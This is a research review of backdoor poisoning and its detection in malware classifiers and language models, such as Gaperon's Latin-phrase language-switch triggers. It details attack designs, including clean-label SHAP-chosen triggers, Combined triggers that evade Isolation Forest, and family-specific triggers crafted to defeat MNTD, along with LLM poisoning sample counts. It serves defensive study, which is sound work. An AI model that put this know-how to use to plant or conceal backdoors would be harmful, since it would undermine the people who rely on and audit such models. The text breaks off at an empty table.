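# Backdoor detection in hand-engineered security features and in language-model representations

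## Backdoors, named features and learned representations

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model's output changes in a way an attacker chose. On all other input, the model behaves normally. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, malware detectors, network-traffic filters and language models, and have put about as much effort into detecting them as into planting them.

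Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, attacked models that use a list of measurements to classify Windows programs as malicious or harmless. One of their triggers sets 17 of those measurements to fixed values, including 41 writable sections, a major linker version of 15 and a timestamp of 1315281300. Most of the 17 are read from the file's header. These values don't make a program safe, but a classifier trained on enough harmless programs that carry them learns to treat them as evidence of harmlessness. It then classifies much of the malware that carries them as harmless too.

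The second example is Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study it in *LLM Forensics*. When an English passage ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French. A different Latin phrase makes it continue in German. The switch works up to 99% of the time.

The malware trigger may be easier to catch than the Latin phrase, because an analyst can print the trigger's 17 values with their names, whereas the phrase's effects inside a network of billions of parameters have no names. But the phrase itself is readable, and the two cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison needs carefully defined terms before any evidence can be used to test it.

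### How a backdoor gets in, and how well it works

Security companies train malware classifiers partly on files that the public submits to shared threat-intelligence platforms, where a pool of antivirus engines labels them. An attacker can submit files but cannot choose their labels. Severi and colleagues therefore added the trigger to harmless programs and relied on the engines to correctly label them as harmless. To choose which features to alter, they used SHAP values, which measure how far one feature pushed one prediction towards a class. Planting a backdoor through triggered training examples with correct labels is called clean-label poisoning. In the older method, as described by the US standards agency NIST (2025), the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and also changes their labels. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but defenders cannot find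 those examples by looking for wrong labels.

Pretraining uses no separate labels; a language model learns to predict what comes next in each text. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, scattered 25,600 samples through the training data in which English text is followed by a trigger and then continues in French, and another 25,600 for German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that only 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger, although 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

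The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it works. When Severi and colleagues allowed themselves to set any eight of the classifier's 2,351 features and poisoned 1% of the training set, the classifier missed more than 97% of the triggered malware that it had caught before. When they used only the 17 features that they could alter in a real file, their best strategy with the same amount of poisoned data had a success rate of 44%. The trigger with the linker version and the timestamp belongs to this second, much weaker kind of backdoor.

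A backdoor's success rate is hard to interpret without other measures. One is accuracy on clean inputs, which a stealthy attack does not change. Another is what Souly and colleagues call near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a look-alike trigger on which the model still behaves normally. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fake Latin phrases per language as controls of this kind, matched in length to the real triggers. Such controls can show that a backdoor responds to more inputs than its author intended. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three-word French trigger works 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The trigger still works at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 69.8%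 of the time in the fifth, which fully reverses the words.

The rate of misbehaviour without any trigger matters as well. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models. In one of them, a planted word made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, but the median random word did so 53% of the time. The 97% figure alone therefore overstates the planted word's effect.

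### What "feature" can refer to

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an object $z$, such as a program or a PDF, from the vector $x = \varphi(z)$ that a classifier works on. Its definition of $\varphi$ also includes features that the model computes and that nobody can observe in the input. This is convenient for evasion attacks, the paper's subject, but for detection it is better to separate the model's input from its internal representation, so that one can look for a trigger in either of them or in the object itself.

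The object is the file, the stream of network packets or the text. The attacker has to change the object itself and keep it working. In software there is generally no way to run $\varphi$ backwards from a desired vector to a file that produces it. The numbers in the vector also constrain one another. For example, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. Severi and colleagues could write their trigger into only 47 of 100 malware samples and still have a sandbox recognise them as malicious.

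The malware classifiers take as input a vector of 2,351 numbers defined by EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs. Engineers chose and labelled these measurements, so this report calls them named features. Some of the names are not very informative. Most of EMBER's inputs come from hashing, which sorts an unlimited variety of strings into a fixed number of buckets and counts what lands in each. An analyst can see which bucket is unusually full but can't readily tell what filled it. After setting the hashed inputs aside, Severi and colleagues had 35 left that they could edit directly. Other malware classifiers take a file's raw bytes as input. Language models take tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

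A neural network's internal representation is what it computes from its input before producing an answer. It consists of long vectors of activations whose directions have no names assigned in advance. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the main representation is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that the model's layers read from and write to. Two tools for examining these representations recur in the evidence. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict one property, such as whether the text is French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that single directions, called SAE features, will correspond to something a person can recognise.

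A model with named inputs can also have a learned representation. Severi and colleagues attacked two classifiers, LightGBM and EmberNN, that use the same 2,351 EMBER input features. LightGBM is a collection of 100 decision trees and has no activations to probe. EmberNN is a small neural network, so a defender could examine its inputs or its hidden layers.

Tokens complicate the contrast between named features and learned representations, because anyone can read them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The model receives the phrase as four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon, and a person can read the same tokens in the prompt. A fixed-phrase trigger is thus at least as readable at the input as a linker version of 15. It is hard to know which phrase to look for, however, because the model's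 vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers and roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token triggers.

A backdoor's trigger can also be a topic, with no fixed wording. One family of backdoors in the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, and a question about Tesla's "gigafactories" can be enough to trigger it. For another family, they trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which the training data never contained. The backdoor still fired, and in one model it also fired up to 97% of the time on the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The model had apparently attached the behaviour to something like "prominent American politician", a category it has to compute because no list of tokens contains it.

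A date trigger can be either a string or a concept. Hughes and colleagues also used a trigger in which the prompt states that the year is 2027, which is a string like any other. A model that had to infer the year from the events a prompt mentions would be responding to a concept. Because "date trigger" can mean either, it is worth checking which kind was detected when someone reports finding one.

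A trigger that is readable in one place also may not be readable in another. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English in Gaperon's residual stream and ran them on prompts containing the Latin phrase. The probes classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, right up to the last layer, even though corrupting the signal at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. An auditor who used these probes there to look for signs of the coming switch would have found none. The trigger could still be detectable inside the model, because the probes were trained to detect French rather than the trigger itself.

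### Three different jobs called detection

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, divide defences into those used during training and those used at deployment. Defenders can use detection during training to remove poisoned examples from the data, and at deployment to reject either triggered inputs or the backdoored model itself. People often quote results for one of these three tasks as if they applied to the others.

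Whoever trains a model can search the training data for poisoned examples. Spectral-signature methods, described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), look for anomalous directions in a learned feature space and discard the training points that stand out along them. The defender has an advantage here because the trigger is in the data, usually many times, even if the defender doesn't know what it is.

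Once the model is in use, a defender can instead screen incoming inputs, though this can only catch an attacker who is already using the trigger. The same survey describes STRIP, which perturbs an input heavily and measures how consistent the prediction remains. A prediction that stays the same suggests that the input contains a trigger. For text, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) gives the example of ONION, a simple filter that needs no access to the training process.

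An auditor who receives a finished model has to decide whether the model as a whole is backdoored, typically with no poisoned data and no triggered input to hand. One approach is trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor. In the version that Yan and colleagues set out, the search looks for a string $t$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x \oplus t),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)\right],$$

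where $x$ runs over clean inputs from other classes, $x \oplus t$ is the input with the string attached, and the loss is small when the model $M$ gives the attacker's presumed answer $y_{\text{target}}$. If a short string drives the loss close to zero across many inputs, the model is suspect. The alternative is weight analysis, deciding from statistics of the parameters. One detector that Yan and colleagues tested takes the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights and feeds them to a classifier trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored. Naming the trigger, as Khilar and Hughes and colleagues try to do, is stricter still than delivering a verdict on the model.

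A probe that flags every prompt containing "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" works perfectly for screening, but it may be useless to an auditor who has never seen the phrase, because building the probe required examples of it.

Detectors for any of these jobs usually give each case a score, and papers often summarise the scores by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model at 0.9 outscores all four clean models, the one at 0.6 outscores three and the one at 0.4 outscores two. The detector therefore ranks nine of the twelve pairs of backdoored and clean models correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Random guessing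 would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. It does not supply a threshold, and a threshold that works for one set of models may fail on the next. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned adapters (small sets of added weights) in which AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and the thresholds did not carry over. AUC also does not account for how rare the bad cases are. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones is respectable by most standards. But with 6,000 poisoned files among 300,000 harmless ones, about the proportions in the malware experiments, it would flag 5,400 poisoned files and 15,000 harmless ones.

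### What a detection result can depend on

The feature space may explain why a detector succeeds or fails. A trigger could be easy to detect among named measurements but hard to detect among activations, or the reverse. There are at least four other possible explanations.

Hughes and colleagues ran two kinds of search for triggers on their benchmark. Three methods that use gradients to optimise a prompt never recovered a planted trigger. A simple look-up, which tries candidate words one at a time and ranks them by attack success rate, put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Both kinds of search used tokens as the feature space, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the look-up drew on about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, inserted at the position used in training, and the gradient methods had no such help.

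Prior knowledge of the trigger can also enter an experiment less visibly. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaperon's activations, with and without the trigger phrase in the SAEs' training text. At one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single SAE feature for the French trigger had an F1 score (a measure combining missed cases and false alarms) of 1.00 when about 1% of the SAE's training examples contained a trigger, and 0.82 when none did. The gap is a fair estimate of how much exposure to the phrase raised the score at that layer. It probably understates what an auditor would lose by not knowing the phrase, because the researchers used triggered prompts to pick the best feature even in the trigger-free condition.

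A defender may also have samples of triggered input, or reference models, which are known to be clean and can be compared with the suspect model. Khilar's method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to it. The score is nearly useless on its own, because it ranks the tokens similarly for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model (correlation 0.78). When measured against a handful of clean fine-tunes, the same score ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an auditor has a clean reference model.

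The last candidate is the strength of the backdoor. On one dataset, Yan and colleagues reduced one detector's accuracy on backdoored models from 100% to 0% by changing only how intensively they trained the backdoor into them.

If a filter misses the malware classifier's poisoned Windows programs while an SAE picks out the language model's Latin phrase almost perfectly, that does not by itself show that learned representations expose backdoors better than named features do. The filter was used to find poisoned training examples without knowledge of the trigger, while the SAE was used to find triggered inputs by people who knew the trigger. The methods also have little in common, and the backdoors differ in strength, 44% against 99%. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain the result. For example, a method that does well on activations might do badly on a list of header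 values for reasons specific to that method.

Attributing a difference in detection to the feature space would require changing the feature space and holding everything else fixed. An experiment on EmberNN could come close to this. A researcher could poison the model once and then run the same outlier filter, with the same settings and no information about the trigger, on the 2,351 inputs of every training file and on the hidden-layer activations those files produce. Any difference in how much poison the filter caught would then come from the representation, at least for that backdoor and that filter.

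## Filtering experiments on Windows malware features

Severi and colleagues did part of such an experiment in 2020. They poisoned LightGBM and EmberNN, then tried to find the poisoned training files with three standard filters, one of which they ran on two different sets of input features. They did not run any filter on EmberNN's hidden layers, so the study does not directly compare named features with learned ones, but it does show how much the choice of features can change the results of the same filter. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. The TrojAI competition, a US government programme on backdoor detection, later reused its trigger designs, and other researchers repeated its filtering experiments in October 2026.

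### What EMBER's features record

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides measurements of 1.1 million Windows programs. It doesn't include the programs themselves, because copyright law restricts sharing harmless software and sharing malware is risky. The training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, and 300,000 unlabelled files. The test set has 200,000 files. A file counts as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors reported it, and as harmless only if none did. This rule excludes doubtful cases, and Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy.

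Each program has a human-readable raw record that lists the names of the functions it imports, the names and sizes of its sections, its timestamp and other details. Code supplied with the dataset converts this record into the 2,351 numbers that a classifier takes as input, discarding most of the names. For example, the code joins each imported function to the name of its library, as in "kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA", and hashes the result into one of 1,024 buckets.

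The following breakdown combines the feature group sizes listed in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (Connors and Sarkar, 2022) with the bucket counts in the original EMBER paper.

| Kind of input | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed buckets | 1,708 | Imported libraries and functions (1,280), exported functions (128), section properties (250), header descriptors (50) |
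| Histogram bins | 608 | Byte frequencies (256), byte frequencies by local entropy (256), characters in printable strings (96) |
| Single measurements | 35 | File size, linker version, timestamp, number of URLs and similar |

The 35 single measurements, which make up 1.5% of the vector, fit the common description of such inputs as human-meaningful features. A histogram bin has a definite meaning, such as the share of the file's bytes that equal 65, but an analyst would struggle to draw a conclusion from it. The hashed buckets are even harder to interpret. These hard-to-read inputs also contribute much of the classifier's accuracy. When Connors and Sarkar trained a neural network on one group of features at a time, it reached 89% accuracy with the byte histogram and 73% with the header information. With LightGBM, the figures were 87% and 81%.

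The description fits the triggers better than the feature space. Severi and colleagues started with 35 single measurements and dropped those that depend on several others, which left 17 they could set in a real program. All 17 have names, and some of the trigger values look absurd to a human reader. One trigger sets the major operating-system version to 38078. A rule against impossible versions would still raise some false alarms, because the attack used only values that already occurred in harmless training files, so at least one harmless program in EMBER has that version number.

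None of the three filters uses the feature names; they treat the features as columns of numbers. After detection, the names can help an analyst work out what a suspicious group of files has in common.

The share of readable inputs has since grown. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version with 2,568 inputs, including 76 string patterns, 88 indicators of errors or warnings from parsing the file, and details of the file's digital signature. This version still uses hashing for some groups of inputs.

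### SHAP values and the two trigger designs

Severi and colleagues chose their trigger features with SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features of one particular file one by one, noting how far the prediction moves each time. The size of a move can depend on which features came earlier, so the SHAP value is the average over all possible orders:

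$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. Suppose a classifier's average score is 0 and higher scores indicate malware. Knowing only that a file has many writable sections raises the score to 1, knowing only that it has no signature leaves it at 0, and knowing both raises it to 3. The writable sections add 1 if they come first and 3 if they come second, so their SHAP value is the average, 2. The missing signature adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1. The two values add up to 3, the difference between this file's score and the average score.

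With 2,351 features, there are too many possible subsets to evaluate them all, so practical versions use approximations or shortcuts suited to a particular kind of model. In the malware study, a positive value means that a feature pushed the prediction towards malware, and a negative value means towards harmless. Summing a feature's values over the whole training set shows which class it tends to push predictions towards, and summing their absolute values shows how much it matters overall.

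The independent design uses the features that matter most overall and picks a value for each one separately. One version uses the rarest values in the data, while the other uses more common values that have little effect on the classifier in either direction. Each value occurs in some harmless file, but once the trigger includes three or four features, no real file in the dataset matches it.

The Combined design avoids this by building the trigger one feature at a time. At each step, it considers only real files that already have all the values chosen so far, and it favours values that are common and typical of harmless software. Hundreds or thousands of real files can then contain the complete trigger, even when it covers 32 features.

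The Combined trigger blends in with ordinary files, but it is less effective. With 1% of the training set poisoned and only the 17 editable features available, it got 17% of malware past LightGBM, whereas the independent triggers got 41% and 44% past it. On EmberNN, the Combined trigger worked 15% of the time and the rare-value trigger 59%. The classifier also learns from ordinary files with values similar to the Combined trigger's, which weakens the trigger's influence.

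### How the three filters work

Severi and colleagues assumed that the defender has the poisoned training data and a small set of clean labelled data, and knows that the attacker will target the most relevant features. Clean-label poison can only be among the files labelled harmless, and 2% of those files carried the trigger. In the main experiments, they ran every filter on only the 32 most important features.

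The spectral-signature filter comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It represents every file as a vector $R(x_i)$, subtracts the mean vector $\bar{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the centred data vary most. Each file then gets an outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

If the poisoned files form a group far from the rest, that group accounts for much of the variation, so $v$ points roughly towards it and its files get high scores. The malware version computed the scores from the 32 input features and removed the highest-scoring 15% of files.

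HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves points in sparse regions unassigned. Poisoned files have identical values in the trigger's features, so they might form an unusually tight cluster. The experiment set the minimum cluster size at 3,000 files. It then computed each file's silhouette score, which compares how close the file is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster, and removed files with a probability based on this score.

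Isolation Forest looks for outliers with random decision trees. Each split divides the files at a random cut-off on a randomly chosen feature. An unusual file usually takes fewer splits to separate from all the others than a file in a crowded region does, so the algorithm averages the number of splits over many trees and flags the files with the lowest averages.

### What the filters removed

Each cell below gives the number of poisoned files removed (out of 6,000), the number of good files removed, and, in brackets, the precision, which is the share of removed files that were poisoned.

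| Classifier and trigger | Spectral signatures | HDBSCAN | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, independent, rare values | 962 / 45,000 (2.1%) | 3,825 / 102,251 (3.6%) | 6,000 / 11,184 (34.9%) |
| LightGBM, independent, low-effect values | 961 / 44,999 (2.1%) | 3,372 / 93,430 (3.5%) | 6,000 / 11,480 (34.3%) |
| LightGBM, Combined | 328 / 45,000 (0.7%) | 1,607 / 115,282 (1.4%) | 204 / 8,927 (2.2%) |
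| EmberNN, independent, rare values | 906 / 45,000 (2.0%) | 3,075 / 137,597 (2.2%) | 6,000 / 14,512 (29.3%) |
| EmberNN, independent, low-effect values | 906 / 45,000 (2.0%) | 2,499 / 125,460 (2.0%) | 6,000 / 15,362 (28.1%) |
| EmberNN, Combined | 904 / 45,000 (2.0%) | 1,610 / 120,401 (1.3%) | 175 / 13,289 (1.3%) |

Since 2% of the files labelled harmless were poisoned, a filter that removed files at random would have a precision of about 2%. Isolation Forest's precision was about 15 times higher on the independent triggers, where it removed every poisoned file and roughly two or three good files for each one. On the Combined triggers, it did no better than random removal, and for EmberNN it did slightly worse, removing 4.5% of all the files but only 2.9% of the poisoned ones.

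The spectral filter performed close to chance throughout. It removed 15% of the files and, in five of the six cases, 15% or 16% of the poisoned files. The counts of good files it removed may include poisoned ones, since they are almost exactly 15% of 300,000, but this barely affects the precision. HDBSCAN removed as much as 64% of the poisoned files, but to do so it also discarded a third of the good files.

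After Isolation Forest filtering and retraining, LightGBM detected 99% of the malware that carried an independent trigger, and EmberNN detected nearly all of it. With the Combined trigger, LightGBM's detection rate rose only slightly, from 83.2% to 83.7%, and EmberNN's fell from 84.6% to 80.3%.

These detection rates are a less reliable guide to the filters than the counts of removed files. After HDBSCAN removed half of one EmberNN poison set, the retrained network detected 35% of triggered malware, down from 41%. The spectral filter removed Combined poison from EmberNN's training data at the rate expected by chance, yet the network's detection rate rose from 84.6% to 96.9%. Differences between training runs may explain some of these changes.

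The Combined trigger was also less conspicuous to a defender with a model trained only on clean data. In experiments where the trigger could use any feature, a clean version of EmberNN often misclassified harmless files carrying an independent trigger as malware, so a defender could look for files labelled harmless that the model classifies as malicious. The Combined trigger changed the clean model's accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3 percentage points on average.

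### The same filter on all the features

Severi and colleagues found that Isolation Forest detected 100% of the poisoned files when run on the 32 selected features, but only about 1% when run on all 2,351. This is the study's clearest evidence that the choice of features affects detection, because the algorithm was the same in both cases. Both sets consist of EMBER inputs, so the difference can't be due to whether engineers or a neural network produced the features.

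The likely cause is that the trigger's features are diluted among the others. In the algorithm's standard settings, each tree makes at most eight splits in a row, each on a randomly chosen feature. If 17 of 2,351 features belong to the trigger, eight splits have only about a 6% chance of using any of them. If ten of the 32 selected features belong to the trigger, the chance is about 95%, and the unusual combination of values has many opportunities to show up.

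The filter worked because the defender picked the right features by assuming that the attacker targets important ones. Part of the improvement therefore comes from prior knowledge of the attack. Using fewer features would not have been enough by itself, since a random choice of 32 of the 2,351 features would contain no trigger feature about four times in five.

Knowing which features are important reveals much less than knowing the trigger, and it is reasonable to assume a defender knows them. Triggers on unimportant features tend not to work. Different classifiers also seem to rely on similar features, so the defender doesn't need to know which model the attacker studied. A 16-feature trigger designed with EmberNN lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82% when the attacker could set any feature.

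The study also tested PDFs from the Contagio dataset (10,000 files with 135 features each) and Android apps from the Drebin dataset (about 129,000 apps with more than 545,000 binary features). The attacks used 30-feature Combined triggers. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, the PDF classifier missed 79% of the triggered malware it had previously caught, and with 2% poisoned, the Android classifier missed 57%. Isolation Forest, run on the complete feature sets, found 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs and none of the poisoned apps.

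Dilution would produce this order, since the trigger takes up 22% of the PDF features and less than 0.01% of the Android features. But the comparison is weak evidence for dilution, because Isolation Forest missed Combined triggers on Windows files even with 32 well-chosen features, so it might have missed these triggers on a reduced feature set too.

### Is the Combined trigger hard to find because it is weak?

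In the original experiments, the triggers that escaped the filter were also the ones that worked least often. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) provide the data to determine whether either property explains the other or the match is a coincidence. They kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only the values, then ran the same three filters on 32 features. They trained LightGBM classifiers on the 2018 edition of EMBER and on the 64-bit Windows files in EMBER2024. They also varied which harmless files carried the poison, because poisoning files that resemble malware makes the backdoor much stronger.

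When Utomo and colleagues poisoned malware-like files, the Combined trigger worked 87% of the time on the 2018 data and 72% on the 2024 data. Isolation Forest found none of the poison in the 2018 data and 2.6% in the 2024 data. When they poisoned randomly chosen files in the 2024 data, the rare-value trigger worked only 16% of the time, and Isolation Forest still found all of the poison. The trigger's strength therefore doesn't explain the filter's failures, which depend on whether the trigger's values look normal together.

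Engineers define these features in advance, so a poisoned file has the same 2,351 numbers whether or not the classifier later learns the trigger. A filter on those numbers therefore has almost no way to respond to the backdoor's strength, though the classifier can still affect which features count as important. In contrast, training shapes a language model's activations.

The new experiments also give reason to doubt the original study's poor results for spectral signatures. On the two independent designs with malware-like files, Utomo and colleagues found 59% to 98% of the poison while removing only 2% of the data, whereas the original study found about 16% while removing 15%. Scaling may explain the difference. EMBER's histogram values never exceed 1, while some header values exceed 4 billion, so without rescaling the direction of greatest variation may mostly reflect file sizes or timestamps.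 The 2026 experiments standardised the features first. If scaling is the reason, the earlier failure came from preprocessing and is weak evidence about what the features contain.

The 2026 study has limits of its own. It changed feature vectors without building working programs, and it tested only LightGBM.

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) did much better against the Combined trigger with another method that still uses the EMBER features, described in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. They first cluster the files labelled harmless, using the 16 most important features. They assume that the largest cluster is clean and train a classifier on it together with the malware. They then measure the classifier's loss, or prediction error, on the remaining clusters, add the clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, and repeat. A poisoned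 cluster should keep a high loss until some of the poison enters the training set, because the classifier can't learn from clean data to treat the trigger as harmless.

With 4% of the training data poisoned, this procedure cut the Combined trigger's success rate from 49% to 1.5%. The resulting classifier wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless files, which might be a problem for a security company. More Combined poison than independent poison remained after the early rounds, so the Combined trigger was still harder to isolate, but too little remained to make the backdoor work well. At 1% poisoning, the success rate was 9% when the researchers discarded the suspicious files and 36% when they instead overwrote the important features in those files.

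The 2024 paper goes too far in attributing the failure of earlier filters to their working outside the model's representation space. Isolation Forest found every file with an independent trigger using only input features, and the 2024 method also clusters files by their input features. That method does use the trained model's loss, however, so the model's behaviour may supply information that distances between feature values leave out.

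The method relies on the same prior knowledge as before. Its developers point out that an attacker could respond with a trigger that mixes important and unimportant features. Such a trigger would probably work less often, but the files containing it would also be less likely to cluster together. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists among the field's main weaknesses the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

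### Images in raw and learned form

Severi and colleagues took their result on the full feature set as support for an earlier finding about images. Tran and colleagues had poisoned CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes with 5,000 small training images each. They added a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, to images from one class and labelled them as another. With a few hundred such images, a neural network usually learned to assign the wrong label whenever the mark appeared.

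They then computed outlier scores on the raw pixels, where poisoned and clean images overlapped too much for the filter to work, and on the activations of one of the network's later layers, where the two groups separated clearly. In one run, training on 500 marked cars labelled as cats made the network misclassify 92% of marked cars. The filter removed all 500, and the misclassification rate fell to zero after retraining. They argue that the mark is such a reliable clue to the label that training amplifies it until it stands out from the ordinary variation between images.

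A lemma in the paper states how far apart the groups must be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the data, let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the means of the clean and poisoned examples, and let the variance of each group be at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The filter is certain to separate the groups, apart from a small share of errors, if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

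When 10% of the examples are poisoned, the condition requires the means to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 2%, the share in the malware experiments, the distance is 17.3. The filter may succeed with less, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the formula shows why rare poison is difficult to filter out of varied data, and harmless software is very varied. A learned representation can help by increasing the distance between the means relative to the variance.

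This comparison comes closer than the malware study to isolating the effect of the feature space, because the images, the poison and the type of score stay the same. However, the researchers reported the layer where the filter removed the most poisoned images on average, and a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned couldn't choose a layer that way. The filter did also work at many other late layers. Raw pixels are also a poor stand-in for named features such as linker version, which have some meaning by themselves, because a pixel's value means little without its neighbours.

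The backdoor's strength seems to affect filtering here, unlike with the malware features. In the main results of Tran and colleagues, the filter left the most poisoned images, 57 of 250, in the run with the weakest backdoor, which worked 74% of the time. It left none in the runs where the backdoor worked more than 97% of the time. This fits the amplification account, since a network that has barely learned the mark should amplify it less.

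The images also carried wrong labels. A car labelled as a cat still has wheels and windows, which may help to separate it from real cats in the network's activations. A poisoned program in the malware study is harmless software with a correct label, so it lacks this mismatch. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on an attack without visible triggers or wrong labels in the training data. There were 100 poisoned images among 800, and the filter could flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case about half, even though the researchers specified which class to search. They attribute the failure to a lack of separation between the poisoned images and ordinary images of the target class. The Combined trigger similarly defeated Isolation Forest by keeping the poisoned files close to real ones.

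It is hard to predict whether EmberNN's hidden layers would have exposed the Combined trigger. *PBP* (2024) reports that backdoors shift the distribution of activations inside neural malware classifiers, so the hidden layers probably contain some trace of the backdoor. But a shift across many files doesn't guarantee that any single poisoned file stands out. The Combined backdoor was also weak in EmberNN, and in the image experiments, poison was harder to remove when the backdoor was weak.

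## Experiments on Android apps and network flows

Isolation Forest failed to find the Combined trigger in training files, but another detector, MNTD, found signs of it in trained classifiers. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) planted the trigger in classifiers that use EMBER's features and tested them with MNTD. In this method, the defender trains thousands of "shadow" models, half of them clean and half with random backdoors, then feeds them all the same inputs and trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses. On 128 clean and 128 backdoored malware classifiers, MNTD had an AUC of 0.919.

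This test favoured the defender more than the filtering experiments did. Yang and colleagues poisoned 4% of the training data instead of 1%, which makes the backdoor stronger. They also built the shadow models' triggers from the 35 features an attacker can edit. Still, the classifiers used the same 2,351 named inputs as before, so those inputs don't make the Combined trigger undetectable.

### A backdoor for one malware family

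Yang and colleagues then designed a backdoor that MNTD would miss. They reasoned that malware authors gain little from protecting other people's malware, so a trigger only has to work on the author's own malware family. Such a trigger should change the classifier less than one that works on all malware.

They tested the idea on 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer and 10,000 yes-or-no inputs, each recording whether an app contains a particular permission, function call or similar element. The trigger is a list $m$ of zeros and ones, and adding it to an app $x$ gives

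$$x^* = (1-m)\odot x + m,$$

which sets the chosen inputs to 1 and leaves the rest alone. The attacker adds things to an app but never removes anything. To choose $m$, the attacker minimises

$$\lambda_1 L(T^*, \text{benign}) + \lambda_2 L(R^*, \text{malicious}) + \lambda_3 L(B^*, \text{benign}) + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

$T^*$ is the attacker's own malware, $R^*$ is all other malware and $B^*$ is harmless apps, all with the trigger added. $L$ is the classifier's loss measured against the desired label, and the last term keeps the trigger small. The best trigger and the poisoned classifier depend on each other, so the attacker alternates between updating the trigger and updating a local copy of the classifier. The attacker then adds the final trigger to correctly labelled harmless apps that make up 0.1% of the training set.

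The triggers for ten malware families had 17 to 47 features and let 74% to 98% of each family's samples evade the classifier. They also let 9% to 66% of other malware evade it.

STRIP, which screens inputs, and MNTD both detected a universal backdoor, which protects all malware. Both performed near or below chance on three backdoors that each protect a single malware family. The table gives the AUC for both methods, using the version of MNTD that also optimises its test inputs.

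| Detector | Universal backdoor | Mobisec family | Leadbolt family | Tencentprotect family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
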